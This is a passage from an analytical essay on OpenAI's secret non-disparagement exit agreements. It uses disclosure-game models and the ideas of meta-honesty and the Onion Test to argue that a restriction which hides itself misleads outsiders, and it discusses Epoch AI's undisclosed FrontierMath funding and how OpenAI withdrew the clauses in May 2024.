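A sender exactly at the threshold must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this estimate has to equal T. Rearranging gives q(½ − T) = (1 − q)T²/2, and the solution is

T = √q / (1 + √q)

With q = 0.25, T is one third. To check, take 100 senders. Twenty-five have nothing to disclose, and their values average one half. A third of the other 75 have values below one third, so 25 senders withhold values that average one sixth. The silent senders are therefore split evenly between those with nothing to disclose and those withholding, and the average value across all 50 is one third, which matches T.

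Even if only one sender in a hundred has nothing to disclose, informed senders with values in the bottom eleventh can still keep quiet. As q approaches zero, so does the threshold, and Grossman's result holds again. As q approaches one, the estimate approaches ½, the receiver's guess before the sender had a chance to disclose.

### How far the models fit former employees

Dye's ignorant manager is a useful comparison for a former employee who has signed a non-disparagement agreement, even though the employee usually has something to say. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats every obstacle to disclosure as a cost of speaking that only the sender knows. If that cost is either zero or infinite, the model is the same as Dye's. A receiver cannot distinguish someone who cannot speak from someone who has nothing to say, and should treat them the same way. In the example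 of the twenty leavers, the people who have signed correspond to Dye's ignorant managers, which is why an observer who knows about them ends up so close to the original 50 per cent.

Bertomeu and colleagues also assume that outsiders do not observe the cost and that the sender cannot disclose it separately. In most settings this is an assumption about how business works, but at OpenAI the self-concealing clause came close to writing it into the contract. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes how, in the later models, unravelling fails when the sender may lack evidence and cannot prove lacking it. A canary is meant to provide a similar kind of proof by letting people who are free of restrictions show that they are.

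The general version of the model is also more realistic because it allows costs between zero and infinity. Bertomeu and colleagues find that senders speak when the benefit of speaking rather than staying silent exceeds the cost. A signer with $2 million at risk might keep quiet about a sloppy security practice but speak out if a catastrophe seemed close. If so, even signers' silence is some evidence against the most extreme possibilities, and the example above, in which they never speak, slightly exaggerates how much information the agreements destroy.

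In all these models the silent party has something to sell, and silence lowers the buyer's opinion of it. A leaver is talking about somebody else's product and would mostly reveal faults, so silence raises the outsider's opinion of the lab. The comparison works better if the company is the seller, because it decides whether its former staff may criticise it, much as Grossman's seller decides what to put on the label. If the terms were public, a company with contented leavers would have a reason to release them from any promise not to criticise it, and people would begin to wonder about a company that refused. They probably wouldn't assume the worst, as buyers do with the unlabelled box, since many companies use non-disparagement clauses out of ordinary caution. Hiding the terms prevents this reasoning because it violates Milgrom's condition that outsiders can detect when someone is withholding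 information.

A more serious difference is that Dye's investors know how common ignorance is among managers, even though they cannot tell which managers are ignorant. They overvalue silent companies whose managers are hiding bad news and undervalue those whose managers have no news, but their estimates are right on average. People watching OpenAI had no idea what fraction of its former employees had signed non-disparagement agreements. If they implicitly assumed that none had, they were wrong in the same direction about every silent former employee, and each additional one made the error worse.

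People also do worse than the models predict, even when someone has explained the rules to them. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could disclose or withhold information that mattered to a receiver. Senders tended to reveal favourable information and withhold the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Silence in the experiment should have lowered the receiver's opinion, so the results do not directly measure how people interpret the silence of former employees. But people who miss the inference in a simple game seem unlikely to make a harder one about contracts they had never heard of. Outsiders also could not learn from feedback, because until May 2024 almost none of them had found out what any particular former employee's silence meant.

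The models also assume that speech is more reliable than it is in practice. Grossman's buyers can check the label on a box by counting the apples. When a former employee says that a lab is careless, an outsider has no quick way to check, and the ordinary duty to protect trade secrets may prevent the employee from producing the evidence. Even without the non-disparagement clause, therefore, what former employees said would have been less informative than a label on a box.

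### Costs to people who signed nothing

While the agreements stay secret, outsiders trust silence too much. Once people learn that such agreements exist but not who signed them, the secrecy instead harms former employees who are free to speak. Suppose one of them left on good terms and has no complaints. If outsiders knew she was free to speak, her silence would multiply their odds of a problem by 0.8. If they know only that nine in ten former employees are bound, it multiplies those odds by 0.98. It takes about eleven such silences to provide as much evidence as one from someone known to be free.

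A non-disparagement clause also makes a former employee's praise weaker evidence that they are content. It removes the critical part of a mixed opinion without requiring anyone to give praise. Someone who would have said "brilliant colleagues, terrible security" can still say "brilliant colleagues". Suppose that half of a lab's leavers are content, half have mixed feelings, and all of them answer when asked. If everyone is free to criticise, only the content leavers give unmixed praise. If nine in ten are bound, then out of 100 leavers, the 50 who are content give unmixed praise and so do 45 of the others. A listener who hears only praise should then be about 53 per cent sure that the speaker is content, up from 50 per cent before the conversation.

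Even former employees who criticise a company openly can be suspected of being bound by a non-disparagement agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* originally listed Geoffrey Irving, then research director at the UK AI Safety Institute, among the former staff who might be bound. A commenter pointed out that Irving had written a critical thread about OpenAI during the fight over its board, and was evidently willing to disparage it. Another replied that this didn't settle the matter, since a person might be "carefully pushing the edge" of what the agreement allowed. Irving had in fact never signed, but the reply was reasonable given what its writer knew. Readers could not be sure that Irving's public criticism included everything he thought.

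According to the same post, many of OpenAI's current employees also did not realise what former colleagues had agreed to. An engineer deciding whether to raise a safety concern might have noticed that none of the people who had left seemed alarmed. If staff had learned about the terms early, they could also have asked the company to change them or found a lawyer in time.

Recruits had even less information. A job offer states the salary, but new employees often learn about the culture only after they arrive, as the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) notes. Recruits can ask former employees, but if those people can answer only with praise, careless and careful employers get similar references, and the careful ones can't use their better record to attract staff.

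When workers are kept silent, worse employers share in the reputation of better ones, which Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) call pooling in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. They studied American employers generally, using reviews on the website Glassdoor, and found suggestive evidence that employers' ratings spread further apart after three states restricted non-disclosure agreements. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that after state restrictions, working conditions improved and employers filled vacancies faster, as one would expect if recruits had been wary of what they couldn't find out.

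Sockin and colleagues also explain why the two sides to a contract won't account for these harms. Workers often sign before they have anything to report, the people who would want the information have no part in the negotiation, and outsiders can't put a price on information they don't know exists. The first reason doesn't fit OpenAI well, because its employees signed the release when they left and already knew what they were agreeing not to say. The other two fit very well, since a future recruit or a government official might have highly valued a former employee's honest opinion, but neither was in a position to outbid OpenAI.

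### Should outsiders have assumed such clauses?

People who deal with legal disputes may think that outsiders who found OpenAI's silence reassuring were naive and partly at fault. Settlements often include promises not to disparage the other side and to keep the agreement confidential, so on this view an informed person should assume from the start that someone who has gone quiet may have signed such an agreement. That person would have treated William Saunders's "no comment" as a possible sign of a restriction and would not have been reassured by it.

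The objection is right about the arithmetic. An observer who initially gives the scheme a 25 per cent chance will give H a 15 per cent chance after twenty silences, and one who initially gives the scheme an even chance will give H 25 per cent. Both are far better protected than someone who started at 5 per cent. A high prior also seems to have statistical support. Sockin and colleagues cite survey evidence that non-disclosure agreements cover 57 per cent of American workers, and 70 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services.

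But those agreements typically protect trade secrets. The figures don't show how many workers have promised never to criticise an employer, let alone how many may not admit to the promise. Settlements are a poor guide too, because they follow a dispute, both sides usually have lawyers, and money often changes hands. If the dispute was public, outsiders can suspect that somebody may have paid for silence, but they have no such clue when an engineer resigns without suing anyone. The post on canaries suggests that exit agreements rarely have terms as extreme as OpenAI's, especially the ban on disclosing them. It offers no survey, but nothing in the objection contradicts it, since secret clauses can be normal in settlements and still be unusual in resignations.

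Employment lawyers and people who had been through a settlement themselves were the most likely to strongly suspect a hidden restriction beforehand. Many of OpenAI's own employees did not, though they had more reason than almost anyone to look into the question, so it seems unfair to expect more of a journalist, a legislator or a student choosing a first job. Sockin and colleagues suggest that workers who hear about employers through personal referrals may escape much of the harm, and Beth Barnes wrote that lab researchers did share criticism with small numbers of people they trusted, but this helps only people who have such contacts.

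Outsiders without the right prior can make bad decisions. For example, two students who differ only in what they happen to know about contracts have offers from the same lab. Both have seen the same twenty employees leave silently, and each would turn down a job if the chance of a serious problem were above 10 per cent. One, whose mother practises employment law, thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the lab secretly restricts what leavers can say. She therefore estimates a 25 per cent chance of a serious problem and declines. The other has barely heard of such agreements, estimates a 4 per cent chance, and accepts.

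Suspecting every lab would be a poor remedy, partly because it would be unfair to labs with nothing to hide. A lab that has no secret agreements, and whose twenty leavers are silent because they have nothing to complain about, deserves the 1 per cent estimate. An observer who gives an even chance to a scheme will still put the probability of a serious problem at 25 per cent, and the lab has no easy way to prove that there isn't one. Suspicion can also leave readers unsure how to interpret silence in general, because a hidden restriction can also make the innocent look guilty. If a settlement prevents an accused organisation from replying, people who don't know about the settlement may take the lack of a reply as an admission.

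Another difficulty for the objection is that OpenAI would have gained little by hiding the restriction if everyone had already assumed that its leavers might be bound. It could have described the restriction on its recruitment page with little harm to itself. Concealment benefits a company only if disclosure would surprise some people. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought about this. The release mentioned a "monetary settlement amount" although there was none, which suggests that someone had adapted a form written for settling disputes, and the confidentiality clause may have come with it. Either way, an outsider who took the silence to mean that leavers were free to speak would have been just as wrong.

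## Why a restriction that hides itself is a worse breach of honesty

Before May 2024, many outsiders believed that people who had left OpenAI were free to criticise it, although nobody had told them so. In its agreement, OpenAI only asked people to keep quiet, which does little to break a strict rule against saying false things. Critics still thought the secrecy was dishonest, and some thought it was worse than the ban on criticism. Two standards of honesty, both known on LessWrong before the affair, help explain why.

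### Meta-honesty

*Meta-Honesty* (Yudkowsky, 2018) starts from a problem with the rule "never say things that are false". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had grown up with that rule but thought it was too strict for most people, who can't always find a true and polite answer to "How are you?" He also knew that he wouldn't always follow it himself, since he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in his attic.

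His replacement was meta-honesty, which asks people to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and fully honest about when they would lie. He stressed that someone who lies to friends about money, for example, isn't excused by admitting it. They would have to be willing to argue in public that even an unusually honest person should lie in that situation.

A listener who knows when someone would lie can judge how far to trust what they say. Yudkowsky imagines telling a friend that he stayed at home last night. The friend can rule out a trip to the cinema, because Yudkowsky wouldn't lie about that. The friend can also rule out a secret date, because Yudkowsky would have said, "Sorry, I can't tell you where I was last night." But the friend can't rule out that he was hiding a marijuana seller from the police, since he openly says that he would lie to protect someone's freedom.

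With the date, he keeps the secret but admits that he has one. People who signed OpenAI's release had promised not to reveal even that much.

Glomarization means refusing to answer a question even when there is nothing to hide. Yudkowsky accepts that it can replace lying on narrow subjects, such as whether a submarine is carrying nuclear weapons. A naval officer can refuse every such question, and people understand why. It doesn't work for "What did you do last night?" Someone who might one day hide a fugitive would have to refuse on every ordinary evening too, because a refusal on only one night would show that something had happened. With so many possible secrets, they would end up answering almost nothing. The police wouldn't know about the habit, so they wouldn't be satisfied by the refusal anyway.

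"Did you sign anything when you left?" is closer to the submarine question, and in theory everyone who leaves an AI lab could agree never to answer it. But people who signed nothing have a good reason to say so, because it makes their opinions more credible. Once they start saying so, anyone who refuses to answer reveals that they signed something.

Yudkowsky also says that people shouldn't use questions about when someone would lie to get at a secret. Two people deciding whether to trust each other might reasonably discuss whether either would lie about robbing a bank. A detective who asks the same thing about last Tuesday's robbery is trying to extract a fact. The person being questioned may say that the question is too specific, or answer a more general one, and should sometimes do this even with nothing to hide. Because refusing is allowed, Yudkowsky could think of no real situation in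 which someone should lie about when they would lie.

### The Onion Test

The Onion Test dates from 2022 and applies to organisations as well as individuals. It treats both as having layers, with strangers seeing only the outermost and close friends or senior staff seeing further in. Each layer may hide the one beneath it, but must not mislead people about what kind of thing is there. A man who says "I usually keep my health private" passes if friends later learn that he has gout and diabetes, but fails if they learn that he runs a cocaine business, even though he does keep his health private.

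A lab might tell the public that its staff sign confidentiality agreements to protect its research. A new employee would then have no reason to be shocked by a long list of technical secrets, but she would have good reason to be shocked if she discovered that former employees may never criticise the company or tell anyone about the ban.

Meta-honesty mainly concerns what people say when asked. The Onion Test is more demanding, because to pass it a company must warn people about the kind of thing it is hiding even if they never ask.

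The test's main weakness is that it depends on what people already expect. If the public were cynical enough, nothing would shock it and every company would pass. OpenAI can't rely on such cynicism, since its agreements surprised even many of its own staff.

### The argument in steps

Nobody designed these standards for exit agreements, but they support an argument that a self-concealing clause is a worse breach of honesty than an ordinary NDA:

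1. Someone bound by an ordinary NDA can truthfully answer the question "Are there things you may not tell me?" They can say yes without revealing any of those things.
2. Someone bound by a self-concealing clause may not give the true answer, because they have promised to hide the restriction as well.
3. If someone asks, they must evade the question, refuse in a way that gives the secret away, or mislead the person asking.
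4. Unless the secret slips out, the listener doesn't know that anything is missing, and so can't correct for it.
5. An ordinary NDA therefore leaves people with less information, while a self-concealing clause also leaves them mistaken about how much information they have.

People who sign such clauses don't have to lie, though critics sometimes overstate step 3 by saying they do. They can decline to discuss the company at all. One man who had signed a similar agreement with another employer said he would do this rather than pick out positive things to say. But a refusal will still either mislead the listener or give the secret away. A listener who hears "I don't talk about old jobs" will probably put it down to tact and still believe the speaker could criticise the company if he wanted to. If the speaker has just been chatting happily about two other old jobs, the listener may guess the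 truth.

Step 4 is why the observer in the earlier example, who did not know about the scheme, became almost certain that a lab had no serious problem after twenty people left and said nothing.

The conclusion compares a secret restriction with an open one on the same information. An open ban on discussing a dangerous accident could easily do more harm than a secret ban on complaining about the canteen.

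### A journalist asks

Suppose a journalist writing about safety at an AI lab asks three former employees, "Would you tell me if you were barred from criticising the lab?"

Maria has signed an ordinary NDA. "Yes," she says, "and I'm not. But I can't tell you how they train their models, so if I go vague on that, don't read anything into it." When the journalist asks whether the lab is careful, Maria says it is less careful than it claims, but that she can't give the best example, so the journalist knows that one exists.

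Tom has signed a non-disparagement agreement with his former lab, and he is allowed to mention it. He tells a journalist, "I'm barred from criticizing the lab. Everyone who leaves signs the same thing, so it doesn't mean I have a complaint." She learns nothing from Tom about the lab's safety, but she knows she needs to ask someone else.

Priya has signed a release like OpenAI's. If she says "Yes, I would tell you", she is lying, and the journalist will conclude that she is free to speak. "No, I wouldn't" is true, but someone free to speak would rarely say it, so the journalist will guess that she isn't. "I'd rather not talk about contracts" is only a little safer. So she laughs, says that journalists always suspect a conspiracy, and asks when the article is coming out. The article reports that Priya, who left in the spring, had no complaints.

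The journalist is trying to find out about a real contract, even though the question sounds hypothetical, so Priya may decline to answer under Yudkowsky's rules. Declining saves her from having to lie, but it doesn't help the journalist, who has never heard of the rules.

Priya could have avoided the problem by telling people before she joined the lab, "If I promise to keep an agreement secret, I'll keep it secret, so never assume that my silence about an employer means I'm happy." She would have revealed nothing, because she had no agreement yet, and people would have known how to interpret her later silence. But hardly anyone thinks of saying this before they have something to hide. People would also then learn very little from her silence, even if she had never signed anything.

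### The company and the person who signs

Priya misled the journalist, but OpenAI created the situation. It wrote the release and could have removed the secrecy at any time. It also knew who had signed, which outsiders did not. OpenAI's secrecy covered its whole practice of collecting these agreements, while each former employee hid only their own.

Three LessWrong users discussed the company's side of this in a conversation that Ruby published there. They were talking about Wave, a company that handles money transfers in Africa and had offered severance pay in exchange for promises not to disparage it. One of them contrasted lying about your height on a dating app with stopping your doctor from telling people how tall you are. Lying only makes your own word less reliable, while silencing the doctor also takes away the means of checking it.

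OpenAI is less to blame if the secrecy clause came from a form for settling disputes than if the company chose it deliberately. The people in Ruby's conversation thought much depended on whether anyone had prompted the company to think about the clause, and whether it then admitted the mistake or defended the practice. Kokotajlo's refusal gave OpenAI at least one such prompt before May 2024.

The people who signed are harder to judge, because keeping a promise is normally a good thing. Beth Barnes wrote in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that signing had probably affected her somewhat, because she wanted a reputation for abiding by what she signed, partly so that labs could trust her with confidential information. METR can test models better when labs share information privately. If evaluators broke their agreements whenever they disliked the terms, labs would have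 a reason to share less, and the public could know less about the risks.

Someone who read the release carefully could have foreseen Priya's interview. By signing, they promised to mislead people who would later ask them honest questions, in exchange for equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, so it was possible, but it seems too much to demand that everyone risk what he did. It is also hard to blame anyone who didn't notice the clause. The duty to refuse was strongest for people who understood the terms, could afford to lose the money, and planned to work in jobs where others would rely on their opinion of AI companies.

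Commenters under the same post disagreed about former employees who had signed the agreements and then taken jobs in AI policy or safety testing without telling anyone they had signed. One called this a real breach of trust. Another wanted evidence about the particular person before saying so. Such evidence might show that someone whose job was to judge OpenAI had said something bland about it while knowing of a serious problem, and had kept quiet because of the non-disparagement agreement rather than ordinary confidentiality. The first commenter replied that outsiders could hardly ever get such evidence.

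That reply is a good reason for employers to ask about such agreements before they hire, but it doesn't show that any particular person did something wrong. A fairer rule would require anyone bound by a secret agreement to ask the company to release them before taking a job that depends on public trust, and to turn the job down if the company refuses. Asking takes little effort, and OpenAI gave the former employee permission to mention the old agreement when asked, although the company was already under public pressure by then.

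Breaking the promise is harder to justify than refusing to make it, but it can be justified. A promise made under threat of losing one's own earnings is weaker than one made freely. The people it misleads never agreed to it, and two parties can't cancel by contract what they owe to a third. But the person who speaks could face ruinous damages, and each broken promise makes the next person's promise a little less credible.

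What a former employee reveals also matters. Saying "I have signed something that stops me criticising them" corrects the listener's false belief without revealing trade secrets or accusing anyone. It is a much smaller breach than publishing a list of complaints, so a former employee who feels that they must break the agreement has good reason to start with it. If they know of a serious danger to the public, they may need to go further, though OpenAI's release allowed them to report it to a government agency.

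### Does silence deceive anyone?

A defender of these clauses could reply that silence asserts nothing, and that outsiders drew the wrong conclusion on their own. This is a complete defence under the strict rule against false statements. Yudkowsky took his version of that rule from an Ursula Le Guin novel in which a wizard never says anything false but may keep the truth to himself.

But people who are kept in the dark often see it differently. *Meta-Honesty* cites *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments, with 3,883 participants, on lies people tell to benefit someone else. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave information out than to tell such a lie. Listeners often thought the opposite, because they cared more about whether the deception helped or harmed them. The paper made Yudkowsky wonder whether his care to avoid literal falsehoods benefited anyone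 else. The experiments concerned well-meant deception, so they don't directly measure how people feel about a company that hides something for its own benefit. They do suggest that avoiding false statements reassures the speaker more than the listener.

The defence also works better for a person than for a company. A woman who won't discuss her old job is only deciding what she herself will say. OpenAI wrote contracts and threatened people's equity to keep them silent. One commenter under Ruby's conversation illustrated the difference with the example of a friend who asks whether your former partner ever cheated on you. You can say "I don't talk about my previous relationships", and your friend will know you haven't answered. Under an agreement like Wave's, the commenter thought, you could only say no or change the subject.

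### When it is right to hide that a secret exists

Yudkowsky doesn't think people must always admit to having a secret. When he hides the fugitive, it is "vital to conceal that a secret even exists", and he thinks it's right to lie even to a friend who asks casually. If he said "I can't tell you where I was", the friend might repeat it to someone who would tell the police.

So meta-honesty does not rule out every restriction that hides itself. A company that needed a month to fix a security flaw might have good reason for one, because engineers who said "There is something about the login system that I can't discuss" would show attackers where to look. The company could defend this secrecy publicly in advance by saying that it never confirms unfixed flaws, and it could explain itself fully once the month was over.

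A permanent ban on mentioning a permanent ban on criticism would be much harder to defend. The company would have to argue that even unusually honest people should hide the ban on criticism from recruits, journalists and officials, and that hiding it protects something more important than those groups' ability to judge the company. OpenAI did not make this argument after Piper's first story. Altman said he was embarrassed, but he was talking about the threat to equity, so his apology is little evidence of whether he could have defended the secrecy.

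Another objection is that meta-honesty is a code for people, and OpenAI never claimed to follow it. That is true, and it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of breaking a code it never adopted. Yudkowsky meant it for people who choose it and are comfortable not trying to seem more honest than they are. He warned others not to declare themselves meta-honest, and worried that the idea might be too subtle to work.

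The numbered argument rests only on the ordinary view that it is wrong to arrange for people to be mistaken about something that matters to them, not on the code. The concept of meta-honesty is useful for identifying what the listener has lost, which is a reliable way to find out when not to trust an answer. If a recruit had asked OpenAI itself whether its former employees were free to criticise it, an honest company would have said no, or at least that it wouldn't discuss its exit agreements.

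### Ordinary reasons for confidential severance terms

Employers had reasons to keep severance agreements confidential long before anyone worried about AI. When a company dismisses someone, it often offers a few weeks' or months' pay in return for a promise not to sue. Dismissals can be bitter, and the employee may not know all the reasons, which may include confidential complaints from colleagues. If the employee then attacks the company in public, it can't easily give its side without revealing those complaints or inviting a lawsuit, which would cost money even if the company won.

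The company also has a reason to hide the amount. If one person receives six months' pay, the next person to leave will ask for the same, even if the circumstances are quite different. The person leaving may prefer secrecy too, since a future employer might otherwise learn about the dismissal. A commenter under Ruby's conversation compared a mutual promise of silence to an agreement between two people after a bad break-up, which lets both get on with their lives without fearing what the other will say.

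These are good reasons for some confidentiality, but they fit OpenAI poorly. OpenAI used the release for people who had resigned, gave them no severance pay, and made them promise silence without promising it in return.

Even after a dismissal, a company can keep the amount paid and the reasons secret while letting people say that they are bound. It only has to add a sentence such as "The employee may tell anyone that this agreement limits what they can say about the company." One former Wave employee negotiated such a right, and Anthropic later told its own former staff that they could disclose their non-disparagement agreements.

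A company might still object that its reputation would suffer if people could say they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Another commenter under Ruby's conversation explained that severance agreements usually make the non-disparagement clause itself confidential, because someone who ominously mentions having signed one can do as much harm as someone who gives the details.

This is the best reason for hiding the clause, but the company could avoid most of the harm by being open. If it announced that everyone who accepts severance pay signs the same agreement, listeners could infer nothing about a person's experience from "I signed one." The statement sounds ominous only when listeners think the company singled someone out. If it did, perhaps because that person had seen something embarrassing, then the suspicion is reasonable and the company has no right to be protected from it.

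However, allowing people to speak isn't enough to inform everyone. The former Wave employee didn't keep her agreement secret, but she rarely thought to mention it, and an acquaintance who had discussed the company with other people for many hours never learned of such agreements from her. Her right to disclose would help a journalist who asked, but to warn people who don't know to ask, the company has to announce the agreements itself.

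People also defend these clauses by pointing out that they are common. One participant in Ruby's conversation imagined a hundred start-ups, ninety-nine of which silence their former staff. The hundredth might look worse simply because its former staff can criticise it. Another gave the example of American letters of recommendation, where exaggeration is so common that universities take an honest mention of a small flaw as a sign that the applicant is terrible.

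The example of the letters shows what is wrong with hiding the clause. Exaggerated letters mislead few people, because universities know that everyone exaggerates and adjust for it. They can do this only because the custom is public. If every professor had to pretend that the letters were frank, a university new to the system would believe them. Likewise, a start-up that worries about being the only one open to criticism could keep its non-disparagement clause but let people mention it, so that readers could allow for the missing criticism.

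### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Organisations can also be bound by contracts that limit what they may say about the contract itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and difficult mathematics problems. The problems have to stay unpublished because a model trained on the answers could score well without being able to solve them. In December OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

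A contract had delayed the disclosure. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, explains that the institute needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement in December. It then announced the partnership without explaining who owned the problems or who could see them. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It also had access to the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems. Epoch AI was still preparing that set in January and would not share its solutions with OpenAI.

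More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems. According to a LessWrong post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. They had signed NDAs that covered only the problems, and most believed that Epoch AI alone would use their work. Those NDAs probably made the misunderstanding worse, because a mathematician who has promised to keep a problem secret so that it doesn't leak would be unlikely to guess that an AI company already owns it. The Onion Test is meant to prevent this kind of surprise.

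But by Epoch AI's own account, the contract left it free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It could have said, "An AI company is paying for this, and we can't tell you which one." Contributors who objected to working for any AI company could then have declined, and those who objected only to OpenAI would have known to be careful. Epoch AI admitted that many contributors were unaware of these details and that it should have been more systematic in telling them.

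OpenAI therefore shares responsibility for the public not learning its name sooner, but Epoch AI was responsible for not giving the mathematicians the partial answer it was allowed to give. Fortune reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in January and said the contract had prevented the institute from disclosing the funding earlier. That is accurate about OpenAI's name, but someone who read only the apology would think Epoch AI had been less free to speak than it was.

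Epoch AI said it was contacting the mathematicians individually to answer their questions. It also promised that future contributors would be able to learn about industry funding and data access before they took part, and that it would proactively disclose sponsors to the public. This did little for people who had already handed over problems they might not have written for OpenAI. The promise could matter to the next contributors, because OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems. To keep it, Epoch AI will have to turn down any sponsor that insists on staying secret.

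## How OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew the clauses

OpenAI withdrew its exit terms in stages between Friday 17 May and Thursday 23 May 2024. The spokesperson's assurance to Piper that Friday covered only equity, so anyone who had already signed the release was still bound by everything they had promised in it.

That Saturday, Altman repeated the assurance more forcefully, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He added that the threat to cancel it should never have appeared in any document or message. Business Insider reported that he promised to leave the provision out of future exit papers. Critics thought this did too little for people who had already left. A former employee who fully trusted Altman could stop worrying about losing her units, but OpenAI could still sue her for criticising the company.

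On Wednesday 22 May, as Piper was publishing the leaked documents, OpenAI told her that it was contacting former employees who had signed "a standard exit agreement" to release them from their non-disparagement promises. In a fuller statement that evening, the company excluded agreements in which the promise was mutual, and apologised for "only changing this language now". Piper called this a huge step forward from Altman's post, because OpenAI had named specific steps and would contact former employees itself.

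OpenAI sent the emails on the Thursday. According to Bloomberg, it was releasing "a majority" of past employees from the clauses, and it also told current staff about the change. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the company had caused. The next day, a week after Piper's first story, Jacob Hilton wrote publicly that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement, and a promise not to disclose it, when he left a little over a year earlier. In the post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, he said his only reason was "to avoid losing my vested equity".

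### Who knew about the threat to equity

In his apology Altman wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." "This" might refer to OpenAI's power to cancel vested units, the staff's use of that power to get signatures, or what the release made people promise.

Altman had signed the holding company's agreement, which included the power to cancel units, about thirteen months before his apology. Other executives signed the papers that departing employees received. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. It is fair to conclude that he knew OpenAI could cancel units, but the signatures don't show that he knew what staff were telling departing employees.

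Altman could reasonably argue that he signed the 2023 agreement without noticing the cancellation provision. Chief executives sign long legal documents written by other people, and few read every page. The provision dated from 2019, so the 2023 agreement probably repeated older wording, and someone signing an updated agreement may look only at what has changed.

However, a lawyer would not normally add such a term without telling the client. OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, so a rule that could wipe out that equity was an important part of the bargain. Some people on LessWrong also argued that Altman could not have believed that one leaver after another was signing away the right to criticise OpenAI in exchange for nothing. That argument is strong if he knew what they were signing, but much weaker if he thought, as some of the signers may have, that it was a routine waiver.

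Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge and whether his signature contradicted his apology. The company answered neither question directly. Companies often avoid such questions on legal advice, so this is only weak evidence against him.

Kwon is in a more difficult position. The short departure letter he signed stated plainly that leavers had to sign a release to keep their units. OpenAI's papers also listed him as general counsel, whose job included knowing what such letters contained. In an internal message that reached Vox, he wrote that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier and that the delay "is on me". That would put the discovery around 20 April, close to when Kokotajlo refused to sign, and his refusal may have alerted the team.

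OpenAI reportedly also gave an earlier date, saying that executives noticed the problem in February and began revising the papers in April. Neither date does much to defend the company, because Lightcap signed a release with the old terms dated 29 April 2024. Rewriting a set of legal forms can take weeks, but OpenAI could have sent one email telling staff to stop threatening people's equity in the meantime.

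A neglected form also cannot explain what happened to the man who hired a lawyer. When he challenged the threat to cancel his units, OpenAI sent him new papers with a threat to exclude him from tender offers. Somebody had to write or approve that change after considering his objection, which is evidence against the company's account of an oversight. Vox could not establish who authorised the change, so it does not show that Altman or Kwon was involved.

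Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made the accusation more directly in 2025. In a three-page declaration, he wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement". He attached it to a brief that the law professor Lawrence Lessig filed for twelve former employees, including Hilton, Kokotajlo and Saunders, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

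According to Futurism, Markov said Altman told an all-hands meeting that he had known nothing of the clause, shortly before Vox published the documents with his signature. This adds to the public record, since it means Altman also made his denial to his own staff. Markov heard what Altman said, but his conclusion about what Altman knew rests on the same signatures everyone else had seen.

Markov had interests on both sides. He had moved to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he had written about Altman. The judge refused to accept the group's brief, saying that it made factual assertions and would not help with the legal questions then before the court. She did not rule on whether Markov was right.

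Musk's case later went to trial, and Altman testified in May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) covered his defence of his character and his dealings with Musk. His general claim to honesty doesn't establish what he knew about one provision in 2023. The evidence supports the claim that Altman approved the power to cancel vested units, but not that he knew how staff were using it.

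### What the emails released people from

OpenAI sent former employees emails with different wording, which affected what each of them could safely do. Former employees quoted their emails in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*.

| What OpenAI wrote | What it covered | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| It "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" | The whole general release, including the secrecy | Every promise, since OpenAI only described its present intention |
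| It was "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" | Two promises | The duty to keep the terms confidential |
| To Beth Barnes: it would release her from those two provisions in the general release, and "does not intend to enforce" them in other documents | Two promises, ended in one document and unenforced in the others | The duty to keep the terms confidential |

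Releasing someone from a promise ends it. A lender who writes "You no longer owe me the $100" cancels the debt, but if she writes only "I don't intend to collect the $100," the borrower still owes it and she might change her mind. A company can also get new managers or owners, who may not feel committed to their predecessors' intentions. OpenAI used firmer language about equity, telling former staff that it "will not cancel" any vested units.

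The difference would matter even if OpenAI never sued anyone. Someone who, like Barnes, wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements would honor one even if OpenAI didn't intend to enforce it, and would feel free to speak only after OpenAI released her from it.

The weaker wording had the advantage of covering the entire agreement. A former employee who received it could reasonably assume that OpenAI would not enforce the secrecy clause either, and one commenter read it that way. The firmer wording ended only the promises it named. OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason for naming so few, since the general release also contained the leaver's promise not to sue over matters such as unpaid bonuses, and giving up the whole document would have meant giving up that protection.

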